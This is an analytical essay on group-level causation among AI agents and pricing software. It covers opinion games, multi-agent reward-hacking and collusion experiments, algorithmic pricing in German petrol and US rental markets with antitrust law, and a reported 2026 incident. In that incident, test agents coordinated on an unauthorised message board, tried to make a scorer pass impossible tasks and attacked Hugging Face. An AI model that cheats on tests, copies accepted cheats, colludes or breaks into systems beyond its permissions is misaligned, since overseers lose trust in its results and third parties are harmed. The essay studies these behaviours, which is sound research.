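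De Marzo and colleagues describe the result as collective memory without individual memory. Supervenience still holds, because the agents' states fix this property of the group. The two groups have the same members but different current opinions, and those opinions are states of the agents. No agent stores a record of how the opinions came about. The program that runs the experiment keeps the latest opinions and copies them into each new prompt. If someone reset them to an even split, the group would lose every trace of its past. The memory is this list of opinions, and it is real in the sense that past events affect later ones through it.

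### Why large groups may fail to agree

An earlier study, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024), used the same kind of game with meaningless opinions, so that bias played no part. Its ten models are now old, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 2 to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Groups could reach full agreement only up to a certain size, which was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its limit at 1,000, the largest size tested. The work was published in *Science Advances* in 2026 as *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*.

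The limit arises mostly because an agent still dissents with a probability of about e^(−2β) when everyone else agrees. A group of N agents therefore has about N × e^(−2β) dissenters at any time, which is less than one only if β exceeds half the natural logarithm of N. That threshold is 1.96 for 50 agents and 3.45 for 1,000. For most of these models, β also fell as the list of opinions grew longer. In the 2026 study of three newer models, with up to 500 agents, β stayed level or rose slightly while the bias weakened, so the older limits may not apply to current models.

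This game and the naming game measure different things, which helps explain why these results seem to conflict with the finding that large groups became more certain in the naming game. The limit of 1,000 concerns whether every agent agrees at once, while the naming-game result concerns which word wins in groups that do agree. The agents also receive different information. In the naming game, an agent whose last five meetings all involved the same word has no sign that anyone uses another.

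### The reductionist's reply

A reductionist can accept all these findings and say that they can be explained without referring to the group. A researcher can find β and h with only one agent, by showing it invented lists with different majorities and recording how often it chooses A. The trap, the tipping point and the number of stubborn agents then follow by arithmetic.

The naming game looks even more favourable to the reductionist. An agent that chooses between two words and remembers up to five meetings can be in 1,365 possible memory states. Flint and colleagues recorded how each model responded in every state, then simulated groups from the stored responses alone. The simulated groups had up to a million agents, according to Quadir, who wrote the university's account of the study. In three cases they compared simulated groups with live ones, and the results agreed closely. On the reductionist's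 view, "conformity trapped the group" is short for "each agent tends to choose what most of the others on its list have chosen".

This reply refutes the extra-power claim, because the group's behaviour follows from one agent's responses and the rules of the game. It also limits the interaction claim. Andrea Baronchelli's team came close to explaining the group by studying one agent in every situation it could meet, although Baronchelli, an author of both naming-game studies, told Quadir, "You cannot understand a traffic jam by studying one car". The interaction claim holds only for less thorough tests, such as asking an agent for its opinion with no companions and no history. It still matters in practice, because many safety evaluations test agents that way.

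The evidence does support calling the group-level quantity m a difference-maker. The response curve P(m) describes how an agent reacts to m, so using it requires a value for m. Fifty agents can split evenly in about 126 trillion ways, and an agent in the opinion game cannot tell them apart, because the names are random and the order is shuffled. Changing the starting value of m changed the final opinion. A simple model containing only m, β and h gave the right answers for nine language models, which is close to what a causal abstraction requires. The quantity m can have an effect even if that effect can be calculated from individual behaviour.

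However, m influences an agent in an ordinary way, through a list of the other agents' opinions that the agent reads. If someone gave it a false list, it would respond to the false majority, and De Marzo and colleagues warn that an attacker could invent peers to manipulate a single agent. This only partly answers the critic who says that nobody can intervene on the whole without changing its parts. An experimenter can change the list without changing any agent's real opinion, but this changes a report of the majority rather than the majority itself.

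In the naming game, no agent receives such a report. The share of agents using a word affects an agent only by changing how likely its next partner is to say that word. That share is not enough to predict what happens next, because agents that use the same word may have different memories. The equations for the naming game therefore track how many agents are in each memory state. A group-level description is still possible, but it simplifies the problem much less than m does in the opinion game.

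### Groups whose members differ

The evidence that m makes the difference depends on the agents being identical. Suppose a group has 30 ordinary agents with β = 2 and h = 0.1, and 20 agents that never change their starting opinion. In two cases, 30 of the 50 agents start with A and 20 with B, so m is 0.2. In the first case, the fixed agents all hold B and the ordinary agents all start with A, and the fixed agents cause the ordinary agents to switch to B. In the second, the fixed agents all hold A and 20 of the ordinary agents start with B, and the ordinary agents move to A. The outcomes are opposite even though m is the same, so the difference-maker claim fails for m. An investigator would have to count the opinions of fixed and ordinary agents separately.

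De Marzo and colleagues mixed ordinary and stubborn agents, but neither they nor Flint and colleagues mixed different language models within a group. Real deployments may well mix models, and their agents may also pay more attention to some others in the group than to the rest.

The opinion games and the study of group size also offered only two options, so agents could not compromise or propose something new. Flint and colleagues did try a version of the naming game in which agents gave short reasons for their choices. Groups still developed preferences that grew stronger with group size, but they have not yet fully tested reversals in that version.

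The agents also had no stake in the result, since an agent lost nothing by supporting fossil fuels and the naming game offered only points. De Marzo told Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, that the work on group size showed "a basic ingredient" and not an ability to cooperate on complex tasks. Agents might have a much lower β if they had evidence that the majority was wrong, or a task that would fail if they followed the majority. A researcher could add such evidence to one agent's prompt and measure its β, then check whether groups escape the trap at the value of β that the equation predicts.

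## Experiments in which small groups of agents break rules together

The agents in the naming and opinion games had no rules to break. Other researchers have given small groups of agents a task, rules to follow and a reward for passing a check, and the agents have often broken the rules. Before calling this collusion, an investigator should find out how often a single agent breaks the rules when it has the same incentives and information. If it breaks them just as often, working in a group has not made the rule-breaking more likely.

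### Three routes to the same breach

Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction*, studied pairs of agents that check each other's work. They report collusion in about 94% of sequences across ten models. Some pairs negotiated openly, in some one agent copied a breach that its partner had already committed, and in others both agents made the same choice without discussing it. "Collusion" might therefore refer to three causes, or to one property realised in three ways.

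One way to test whether collusion is a real cause is to change the reward. Suppose two agents each write a weekly report and check the other's. A careful report takes 4 points of effort and a shortcut takes 1. An approved report earns 10 points and a rejected one earns nothing. If both agents take shortcuts and approve each other's reports, each nets 9 points a week, instead of the 6 it would net from careful work. The owner then starts giving the checker 2 points for every shortcut it rejects.

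- In a silent pair, each agent approved shortcuts only because rejecting them paid nothing. Both now reject them.
- In a negotiated pair, both agents will go back to careful work for good after any rejection. They keep approving, because a rejection earns 2 once and costs 3 in every later week.
- An agent that copies its partner without considering the reward carries on as before.

In all three pairs, mutual approval lets poor reports through. In that respect it is one property realised in three ways, although this is nearly true by definition, since a report gets through by being approved. But the pairs approve for different reasons, and the bonus stops only one pair. An owner who knew only that the agents colluded could not predict whether the bonus would work.

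A stricter definition would exclude some of these pairs. *Colosseum* (2026), a method for auditing groups of agents, measures whether some agents coordinated to pursue a hidden goal and how much this harmed the original task. Agents have to act on the goal, not just talk about it. The silent pair would not count, because neither agent coordinated with the other.

### Cheating with no example to follow

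Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments that distinguish agents who independently make the same choice, without communicating, from agents who copy one another. Agents received programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade them to bypass the tests and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made its program pass the faulty test. Most of the 17 experiments used a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

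When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of their teammates' submissions. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% cheated. The increase could have come from belonging to a team or from the team instructions, which also explained that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Further comparisons separated these two explanations.

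| | Without the explanation | With the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 4 of 60 (7%) | 30 of 68 (44%) |
| In a team with an empty record | 4 of 68 (6%) | 133 of 408 (33%) |

The explanation made a large difference, and being in a team made little or none. The figures come from three separate experiments, so the gap between 44% and 33% may not mean much. Team size didn't matter either. In another experiment with an empty record, none of the 155 agents in teams of 7 cheated, and 2 of the 159 in teams of 256 did.

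In one round, 133 agents cheated. Each had the same incentive and had seen nobody else's work. Tests on lone agents with the same instructions would have predicted widespread cheating, so the claim that interaction between agents caused it fails for this round, even though an observer might say that the teams had colluded.

### Copying an accepted shortcut

From the second round on, the record showed each teammate's code labeled "accepted" or "rejected". Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

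This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of seeing a cheat, because Vaid did not randomly assign which agents saw one. An agent working on a tempting problem was more likely to have cheating teammates and also more likely to cheat whatever it saw. If each agent had cheated independently with a probability of 33%, only about one in 400 agents in the teams of 16 would have had 15 honest teammates. The agents who saw only honest work therefore probably came mostly from small teams, or from problems on which few agents cheated.

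Vaid's later experiments avoid this problem by planting the record. With the same model, adding one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96%. The same change took GPT-4.1 from 9% to 86% and GPT-5.6 Terra from 17% to 58%. Adding a line to the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered copying from 96% to 68%. Rejection alone gave limited protection. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated too.

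Vaid suggests that agents take an accepted cheat as permission to cheat, much as people break rules more readily after seeing others do so with approval. Agents may also learn a working method from the record, which would explain why some copied rejected cheats. Both explanations concern how a single agent responds to what it reads.

An example of cheating and a sign that the system accepted it are enough to produce most of the effect, even without a teammate. When the record presented an accepted cheat as a teammate's work, all 84 agents copied it. When it presented the same cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 did. In another experiment, an example with no named source raised cheating among lone agents from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60, and attributing the example to a teammate whose work had been accepted made no further difference.

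Vaid concludes that testing agents in isolation misses this kind of misbehaviour. Tests with an empty record do miss it, but an evaluator could find it by giving a single agent a made-up record. As in the naming game, the claim about interaction is much weaker when the tests on individual agents are thorough. Teammates still matter in practice, because one of them usually has to cheat first. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater and no labels, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

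### Whether a cheat keeps spreading

How far cheating spreads also depends on which model reads the record. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which Vaid showed it an accepted cheat. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained models to cheat on coding tasks and showed the resulting submissions to 14 models without that training. After seeing ten submissions from one of the trained models, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated 84.9% of the time and GPT-5.5 0.4%. Almost no cheating spread when the researchers left out either of two stages in the trained model's preparation, so the spread also depended on what the submissions contained.

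Hu and colleagues also removed the original cheater and let each new agent learn from the previous one's passing submissions. Their analysis asks when a small share of cheats will grow. A rough version needs only a few quantities. Let x be the share of cheats among passing submissions, k the number of submissions that each agent reads, θ the chance that it cheats after reading exactly one cheat, and u the chance that it solves the task honestly after reading none. When x is small, about kx of the agents read a cheat and about kθx copy it, while about u pass honestly. The next share is therefore roughly

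x × kθ/u,

which grows if kθ is greater than u. Suppose k is 5 and θ is 0.1. Cheats spread if agents solve 40% of tasks honestly, but die out if they solve 80%. This fits what the researchers found. On the full set of tasks, honest solutions generally diluted the cheats, while on hard tasks cheating persisted in several chains after the original cheater had left.

A researcher can measure θ and u with one agent and made-up submissions, so explaining the copying requires no extra causal power. But the chance of copying may not stay fixed. In one series of chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents, cheating increased after the original cheater left, and the justifications written into the code became more common and more persuasive. The chains had produced arguments that nobody had tested on a single agent. This supports the interaction claim better than the copying does, although a researcher could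 collect those arguments and test them on one agent.

### Alliances and rising prices

Open negotiation is different, because an agent may gain from a deal only if another agent keeps it. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied 15 group failures. In one, three agents compete for a single processor. Each agent has a six-hour job followed by a four-hour job, and only 20 hours are available at a low price. An agent that finishes a job can move one of the others to the front of the queue.

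If no agent uses its power to promote another, the three six-hour jobs take 18 hours. That leaves two cheap hours, which is too few for a second job, and no agent can afford one at the higher price. If agents A and C keep promoting each other, they finish both their jobs in exactly 20 hours and B finishes neither of its own. A used its power after its first job in four of six trials, and it never promoted B. C promoted A in four of the six trials. In some logs, A wrote that it was "creating an ally".

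When each promotion cost $80, the alliance ended early. Once A had finished both jobs, promoting C again would have cost A money and brought it no benefit. The fee therefore showed that the deal lasted only while both agents had something to gain, as with the negotiated pair once they had no more reports to write.

This is good support for the interaction claim. If the other two agents never promoted anyone, A would gain nothing by promoting C, so a test with such rivals would give A no reason to form an alliance. However, Huang and colleagues compared free promotion with paid promotion, so their results don't show what A would do in that test. A could have made the same first move with unresponsive rivals, since in some trials the reason it gave was to disrupt its competitors.

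The evidence from their simulated market is weaker. Three sellers with a cost of 10 set prices for ten rounds and could send one another public messages. The researchers counted a run as collusive if prices rose gradually or stayed high. That happened in one of five runs with basic instructions, none of five with advice to value long-term returns, and three of five when the sellers also had a patient, long-term persona. If personas had no effect, all three collusive runs in the last two conditions would fall in the persona condition by chance one time in twelve.

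Huang and colleagues' formal definition of collusion also requires that the other sellers' responses deter price cuts, but the count uses only prices. A researcher could test whether the sellers were responding to one another by replaying two sellers' prices and messages to the third, then changing them. If the third seller raised its price regardless, its own instructions would explain the rise.

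### Whether safeguards on single agents are enough

Only the prompts changed in the market experiment, although Huang and colleagues say that they isolated causes by changing how the agents interact while keeping their prompts fixed. The same is true of a medical experiment in which five agents worked in sequence on a treatment plan. The second agent proposed the correct plan and the third, a senior clinician with strong biases, proposed a wrong one. The final plan was correct in all ten runs when the last two agents had no information about the clinician's standing, and wrong in all ten when their prompts emphasised the clinician's experience. The prompts clearly made the difference, but a single agent given the same notes and prompt might produce the same result.

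In another experiment on conformity, seven agents relied on popular sources and three checked specialist ones. A further agent had to judge whether a false news story was true, and its final verdict was wrong in six of ten runs. We can't tell whether it followed the majority or just misjudged the evidence, because there was no comparison in which it read the same evidence without the seven repeated opinions.

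Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4o alone on four ambiguous requests, such as a trip to "Springfield" with no state given. Each time, it asked for details or pointed out the problem, and the researchers argue that models can lose this ability inside a group. But in the group, the model also has to divide the request into tasks for other agents. That job could itself discourage questions, so a fairer comparison would give the same job to a lone model.

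The researchers conclude that existing safeguards on individual agents cannot prevent these failures by themselves, but their evidence mostly concerns instructions. In one experiment, five agents shared a limited supply of computing power, and excessive requests reduced everyone's share. Telling each agent to prioritize avoiding overloads improved efficiency but did not eliminate overloads. This shows that the instructions were insufficient, but it doesn't show that better training would also fail. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 refused to copy, which shows that an individual disposition can sometimes block the spread completely, at least on that task.

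Changing the information that agents share can also reduce cheating when the individual agents are susceptible. In one of Vaid's experiments, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing one teammate's unlabelled cheat. The number fell to 12 with one warning from an honest teammate and to 2 with two warnings. Warnings were less effective once the record had labelled the cheat as accepted. In a separate experiment, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning in that case, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

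## Pricing software in real markets and the legal test for agreement

Economists who study petrol stations or landlords can't give an agent a false record or pair a pricing program with an unfamiliar one, as experimenters can. They often don't know which sellers use pricing software, so they have to work that out first and then find comparisons that approximate an intervention.

### Petrol stations in Germany

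German petrol stations must report each price change within a minute. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021) used these reports to follow 16,027 stations from 2016 to 2018. According to the trade press, software that sets petrol prices with machine learning became widely available in Germany in 2017. The researchers had no list of the stations that adopted it.

Instead, they inferred which stations had adopted the software from changes in their pricing. For each station, they tracked how often it changed its price, by how much, and how quickly it responded to a rival, then found the week in which each measure changed most sharply. They counted a station as an adopter if the sharpest changes in at least two of the three measures fell within four weeks of each other. This gave 3,323 adopters, and over half of the changes fell in the spring or summer of 2017.

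Adopters might also have had better managers or faced different local conditions. To reduce this problem, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's other stations that had adopted. A brand's headquarters often helps stations pay for new technology, and conditions at one station should not affect the headquarters' decision. The method approximates an intervention if that decision affects a station's margin only through the software.

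Adopting the software raised a station's margin over the wholesale price by an average of 0.8 cents a litre, or about 9%. The average margin did not change significantly at stations with no competitor in their postal code. If the software had helped mainly by predicting demand, margins at those stations should have risen too.

The most informative comparison covers postal codes with exactly two stations. The table compares them with similar markets where neither station adopted pricing software. The intervals are calculated from the researchers' reported standard errors.

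| Stations that adopted | Change in average margin (cents a litre) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| One | −0.8 | −2.4 to 0.8 |
| Both | 3.2 | 0.8 to 5.6 |

The 3.2-cent increase amounts to 38%. If each station's software had raised the market's margin by a fixed amount, whatever the other station used, one adopter should have produced half the effect of two, or 1.6 cents. The interval for one adopter excludes that figure, so the effect of one station's software seems to depend on whether its rival has software too, which is a relation between the stations.

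This supports the interaction claim, because someone who had studied the software only at stations without a rival that had adopted it would have predicted no rise. It also gives some support to the difference-maker claim, since the margin changed only when both stations adopted. But the pairs of stations that adopted may have used many different combinations of programs, and the study could not check whether every combination had the same effect.

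The rise was also gradual, with an estimated increase of 0.6 cents in the first six months after both stations adopted the software, 1.2 cents in the next six, and 3.9 cents after a year. Only the last figure is significant at the 5% level. Assad and colleagues suggest that the programs gradually learned not to undercut each other. They argue that if the programs had simply failed to learn to compete, margins would have been high at first and might then have fallen. Their argument is reasonable, but another possible explanation for the delay is that station owners needed a year to trust the software's recommendations.

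Once both stations had adopted pricing software, the chance that one matched the other's price cut within five minutes rose by about 18 percentage points. Their responses to price rises showed no similar change. The kettle programs behaved similarly, making price cuts unprofitable by matching them. Undercutting fell by an estimated 13 percentage points from about 10%, but it can't fall below zero, so the estimate is clearly imprecise.

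The main result held when the researchers changed their method. Two of them, Clark and Ershov (2023), summarise a revised version of the study that used four markers of adoption, including how prices responded to crude oil and the weather. The estimated rise in margins was about 15% on average, and almost 40% in markets of two or three stations where every station had adopted the software. The version that Assad and colleagues published in 2024 also reports that margins in these small markets rose only if all the stations adopted it.

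### What the petrol data cannot show

Assad and colleagues did not see the pricing programs, and even the identity of the main supplier is uncertain. Harrington (2024) writes that German gas stations widely adopted software from a Danish company, a2i Systems. But a2i told the team that it had never been active in the German market, although it had advertised otherwise.

The data also don't show whether two stations in the same town used the same program. One supplier could have coordinated both prices, or two separate programs could have adapted to each other, as the Q-learning programs did. A regulator would need to know which happened, because separating the stations' data would help in the first case and might do nothing in the second.

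A third possibility is that some brands' headquarters introduced the software together with a less aggressive pricing policy. Margins might then have risen most where two such brands faced each other. In that case, the group-level cause would be the two policies, and the programs would only have carried them out. The results also rest on few markets, since both stations adopted the software in only about 100 of the nearly 1,300 two-station markets.

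### Apartment rents in the United States

The best recent field evidence concerns rents, where researchers could identify the pricing software in use. Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, did this by searching archived industry surveys, press releases and the social media profiles of property managers. They matched what they found with rents and occupancy in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. The two dominant products were YieldStar, owned by RealPage, and LRO, which RealPage bought in December 2017.

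Pricing software might simply react faster to the market. During the recession of 2008–2010, buildings that used it charged lower rents and had fewer empty apartments than comparable buildings. During the recovery, they charged higher rents and had more empty apartments. The lower rents during the recession are good evidence of faster reactions, because coordination alone would not have reduced rents.

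The software might also recommend rents that maximise its users' combined profit. Suppose a landlord with 100 tenants considers raising the rent by $50 a month. Three tenants would leave, one of them for a building that uses the same software. Each tenant currently brings in $1,700 a month more than they cost. The landlord would gain 97 × $50 = $4,850 and lose 3 × $1,700 = $5,100, a net loss of $250 a month. But the other building would gain $1,700, so the two owners together would gain $1,450. A program that maximised their combined profit would recommend the increase.

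Calder-Wang and Kim tested whether each landlord maximised its own profit or users of the same software maximised their combined profit. They could not see landlords' costs, so they estimated how renters in ten cities respond to rents and used this to calculate what the costs must have been in each case. Under the right assumption, the calculated costs should be unrelated to factors that do not affect actual costs.

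For the period before the 2017 acquisition, this test favoured the hypothesis that the users of each product maximised their combined profit. It found no significant evidence of coordination between YieldStar users and LRO users, and the result for the merged company was inconclusive. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate the extra cost at about $25 a month for each of 4.2 million homes, which is roughly $1.3 billion a year, though they give a total of $1.5 billion.

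The contrast between the two products is valuable evidence for a group-level cause. Landlords in both groups used pricing software, but the markups fitted coordination only among those who shared a product. If that is right, installing software explains the extra $25 only if we add that nearby competitors installed the same software. The evidence still depends on the model of demand. Calder-Wang and Kim use "coordination" to mean markups that fit joint profit maximisation, which is close to the first sense of collusion, and they say they did not detect an "act" of coordination.

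Sharing data can also change rents when every landlord pursues only its own profit. In a preliminary draft, *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) try to separate this effect from that of collusion. They work out which costs could explain the observed rents if landlords shared information in some way but did not punish one another over time. If no plausible costs could explain the rents, that would suggest punishment, and so collusion in the second sense.

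A PYMNTS article argues that fixed capacity can explain why the $25 estimate is so small. Full buildings cannot take in tenants who leave a rival. In the example above, if the second building had no empty apartments, it would gain nothing from the first landlord's rent increase, and the two owners would have no reason to coordinate on it. Fixed capacity limits how much landlords can gain from coordination, but it does not show that they gained nothing.

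### What a plaintiff has to prove

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against price-fixing, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A plaintiff has to show that the competitors agreed, so two petrol stations do not break the law merely by watching each other's signs and charging the same high price.

Firms seldom put such agreements in writing, so courts look for "plus factors", further facts that make independent action unlikely. One is conduct that would hurt a firm unless its competitors were doing the same. According to *Algorithmic Pricing, Rising Rents, and the Future of Antitrust Law* (2026), courts in the pricing-software cases considered whether the conduct would have been irrational without collusion.

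This test works less well for programs that learn. If a program keeps its price high only because its rival would punish a cut, it could meet the test even though neither program has promised anything.

If there was an agreement, a court must also decide which rule to judge it by. Plain price-fixing between competitors is illegal under the per se rule, whatever its effects. Under the rule of reason, the court weighs the agreement's harm to competition against its benefits.

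### RealPage

Renters began suing RealPage and many landlords in 2022. They allege that competing landlords gave RealPage private data on rents and occupancy, and that its software used the data to recommend rents to all of them. A federal court in Tennessee took over the cases. It accepted that the complaint described coordination between landlords but applied the rule of reason.

*Algorithmic Pricing, Rising Rents, and the Future of Antitrust Law* recounts that the court pointed to "imperfections" in the alleged conspiracy. Landlords joined at different times, did not communicate directly and sometimes set the final rent themselves. The court also noted that the alleged conspiracy had no means of enforcement and that algorithmic pricing was new. But an economist might expect most of these features even if the software raised rents. Landlords who share an adviser have less need to talk to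 one another, and advice can influence the average rent even if some landlords ignore it.

The US Department of Justice sued RealPage in August 2024, and the case led to a settlement in November 2025. Realtid's *Hyresvärdar betalar 3,3 miljarder efter misstänkt algoritmkartell* reports that on 15 October 2026 the Tennessee court approved settlements totaling $359.9 million between the renters and 41 property companies. The companies deny doing anything illegal. RealPage is not part of these settlements, and the renters are still suing it and the remaining defendants.

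These settlement payments are weak evidence about causation. According to the official notice to renters from the law firms Scott+Scott, Robins Kaplan and Hausfeld (2026), the court "has not decided who is right or wrong". A landlord might settle because it expects to lose or because a trial would cost more, so the size of the settlement fund doesn't show how much the software raised rents.

### Cendyn

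Hotel guests in Las Vegas brought a similar case against Cendyn, a software company, and several hotels that used its pricing recommendations. They claimed that the hotels had agreed with one another to use the software and follow its prices. According to Mondaq's *Algorithmic Pricing First Appellate Decision Settlement and New Legislation Part 2*, they also claimed that the hotels' separate licences had raised prices "in the aggregate". A federal court in Nevada dismissed both claims, and the guests pursued only the second on appeal.

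In August 2025, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected the second claim too in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*. The court accepted that hotels would break the law if they agreed among themselves to follow a third party's recommendations, but the guests' remaining claim concerned hotels that had each bought a licence independently. According to Morrison Foerster's *Algorithmic “Collusion” Theories* (2025), the court required a causal link between the disputed agreement and a restraint of trade, and the guests had not alleged one.

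The German results show why it matters whether a court considers licences one at a time or together. In a two-station market, a court would find no effect on margins if it examined the first station's licence while the second had no software, but a 38% rise if it examined both licences together. The Las Vegas guests had no such evidence, and even strong evidence of a joint effect would not prove that the hotels had agreed to produce it.

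The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion* objects that the ruling would exempt a common practice from scrutiny, even though experts agree that the practice can raise prices. US antitrust agencies have also argued for a broader idea of agreement. Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Implications of Algorithmic Pricing* (2025) explains their view that a software company can invite competitors to act together, and the competitors can accept by signing up, without agreeing directly with each other. The Ninth Circuit's ruling makes it harder for plaintiffs in its region to win on that theory unless they can show more than separate purchases.

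### Rules that target the software

Legislators can avoid some of these difficulties by regulating the software itself. McQuade (2025) argues that existing antitrust law doesn't deal adequately with the RealPage scheme and that new laws should target its critical features. Several American cities have passed such laws. Philadelphia bans software that helps landlords coordinate prices by collecting private data and recommending rents, according to Mondaq's *Legal and Legislative Challenges to Landlords' Use of Algorithmic Pricing Gain Traction*. Renters there can sue for three times their losses. RealPage has challenged a similar law in Berkeley, arguing that it violates free speech.

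California's Assembly Bill 325, which took effect in January 2026, covers more than rents. It forbids using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or coercing someone into adopting the price that such an algorithm recommends. It also makes cases under the state's antitrust law easier to start, because a complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to exclude independent action.

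A ban on pooling landlords' private data changes how they are connected, and it could reduce rents whether the extra cost comes from shared information or from recommendations that serve combined profit. A city therefore need not know which is responsible. However, the ban would not stop programs that learn from public prices, as the German stations' programs could.

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids anticompetitive agreements and also "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation. In the *Eturas* case of 2016, the operator of a travel booking system sent agencies a message about a cap on discounts. The EU's highest court held that agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have taken part in a concerted practice unless they distanced themselves from it, for example by objecting.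 A concerted practice still requires some contact between competitors, even if only through a third party, so two programs that only watch each other's public prices would probably fall outside the rule.

### Responsibility without a further cause

Suppose two towns each have two petrol stations that use the same pricing software and charge the same prices. In the first town, the owners met and agreed to install the software. In the second, each owner bought it without knowing about the other's purchase. An engineer trying to lower prices would make the same changes in both towns, but a court would probably find a violation only in the first.

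The agreement may still be a cause in the first town, since without it the owners might never have bought the software. But once the programs are running, knowing about the agreement does not help the engineer predict the prices they will set. From the agreement, the court can learn that the owners chose the arrangement together, which is a reason to hold them responsible for it.

Courts also need a way to assign responsibility when harm depends on two parties together. In the German two-station markets, removing either station's software would apparently remove the whole rise of 3.2 cents. If a court charged each owner for the difference their software made, the total would be 6.4 cents, twice the actual harm. If it charged each owner only for the rise their software would have caused without the other's, neither would owe anything. American antitrust law avoids dividing the harm by making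 each member of a conspiracy liable for all of it, though plaintiffs cannot recover the same loss twice.

Lawmakers could assign responsibility without requiring proof of an agreement, for example by penalising any seller that fails an audit of its regret. Clark and Ershov note that authorities have traditionally looked for communication partly because people's pricing rules are hidden, whereas an algorithm's rules are in its code. An authority with access to the code could ban particular rules or test them in simulated markets before sellers used them. It would still have to decide whether to blame the seller who chose the program, the company that wrote it, or both.

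## Reports on large groups of agents that acted together

People who investigate language-model agents often have more messages and written reasoning than anyone can read, whereas economists who study petrol stations can see the prices but not the programs that set them. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Commentators and some of the agents called the attackers a swarm.

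### What the agents did

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to measure how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software, and it meant each agent to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them instead used an unauthorised message board. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files there between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research wrote the report after six days at OpenAI.

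Whether "the swarm attacked" is true depends on which agents count as the swarm. The 700 attackers were about 58% of the agents that used the board, but at most a few per cent of those that OpenAI launched. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined.

Many of the test's tasks were impossible, which its designers had not intended. Agents stuck on these tasks worked together to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway, and they attacked Hugging Face because they hoped to find information about the scorer there. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they had misunderstood how the scoring worked, and the attack did not improve their scores.

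The agents divided the work into what they called lanes, and a few of them assigned work to others. The most active coordinator of the cheating project sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was running. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to that coordinator. Agents also settled on words for asking others to wait and for blocking a plan. When the agent responsible for a shared file disappeared, a second agent announced a countdown, received no objections and replaced the file. The first agent later returned and thanked the second.

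These customs did not always work. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a riskier plan and then went ahead. Another complained that its peers were blocking its work and had ignored its requests to pause. OpenAI concluded that the swarm was "not a perfectly coherent intelligence".

### Agents that gave up their own runs

Some of the group's experiments were likely to make the agent running them fail its own task. Recruiters looked for agents with little computing budget left and pressed them to volunteer. One volunteer reasoned, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective."

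This is the incident's best support for the interaction claim. Once an agent's run has ended, only other agents can use what its last experiment revealed, so a lone agent would have gained nothing from such an experiment, however capable it was. METR also thinks the group reached other milestones that even long-running lone agents would probably have missed. Nobody tested this, and METR says it is hard to tell how much the coordination helped.

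Evidence from other swarms suggests that some of the benefit is speed. Understanding AI, a newsletter, describes a test of Claude Opus 5.5 in which 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30 in two hours, but the smaller groups caught up when given longer. It also cites an estimate by Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher, of how the speed of swarms running on GPT-5.6 Sol increases with their size. In the usual formula, n agents work n^λ times as fast as one. Ord puts λ between 0.5 and 0.7, so 100 agents would work 10 to 25 times as fast as one. However, researchers at Microsoft and Berkeley found one task that a team completed and a lone agent never finished.

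Several of the volunteers believed that the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so their sacrifices may not show that they put the group's interests above their own. Suppose an experiment would raise 300 other agents' chances of passing by one percentage point each, which is worth three extra passes on average. An agent that gives another's pass a weight w, compared with 1 for its own, will volunteer if 3w is greater than its own chance of passing. The weight must be above 0.17 if that chance is 50%, but only above 0.007 if it is 2%. An agent that expects to fail can therefore volunteer while caring very little about the others.

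METR describes one agent that still expected to pass. It proposed a type of risky experiment and prepared to run one itself, but cancelled shortly before submitting its work because the risk to its own task was too high. This fits the calculation, though one case is weak evidence. An experimenter could test it further by making the same request to agents with different chances of passing and measuring how quickly they stop volunteering.

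### Reasons for joining and refusing

METR had an AI model classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Each agent could fall into several categories. The model classified 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as seeking solutions or records of earlier attempts. Only 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping their peers. Most agents therefore had a reason to join that came from their own task.

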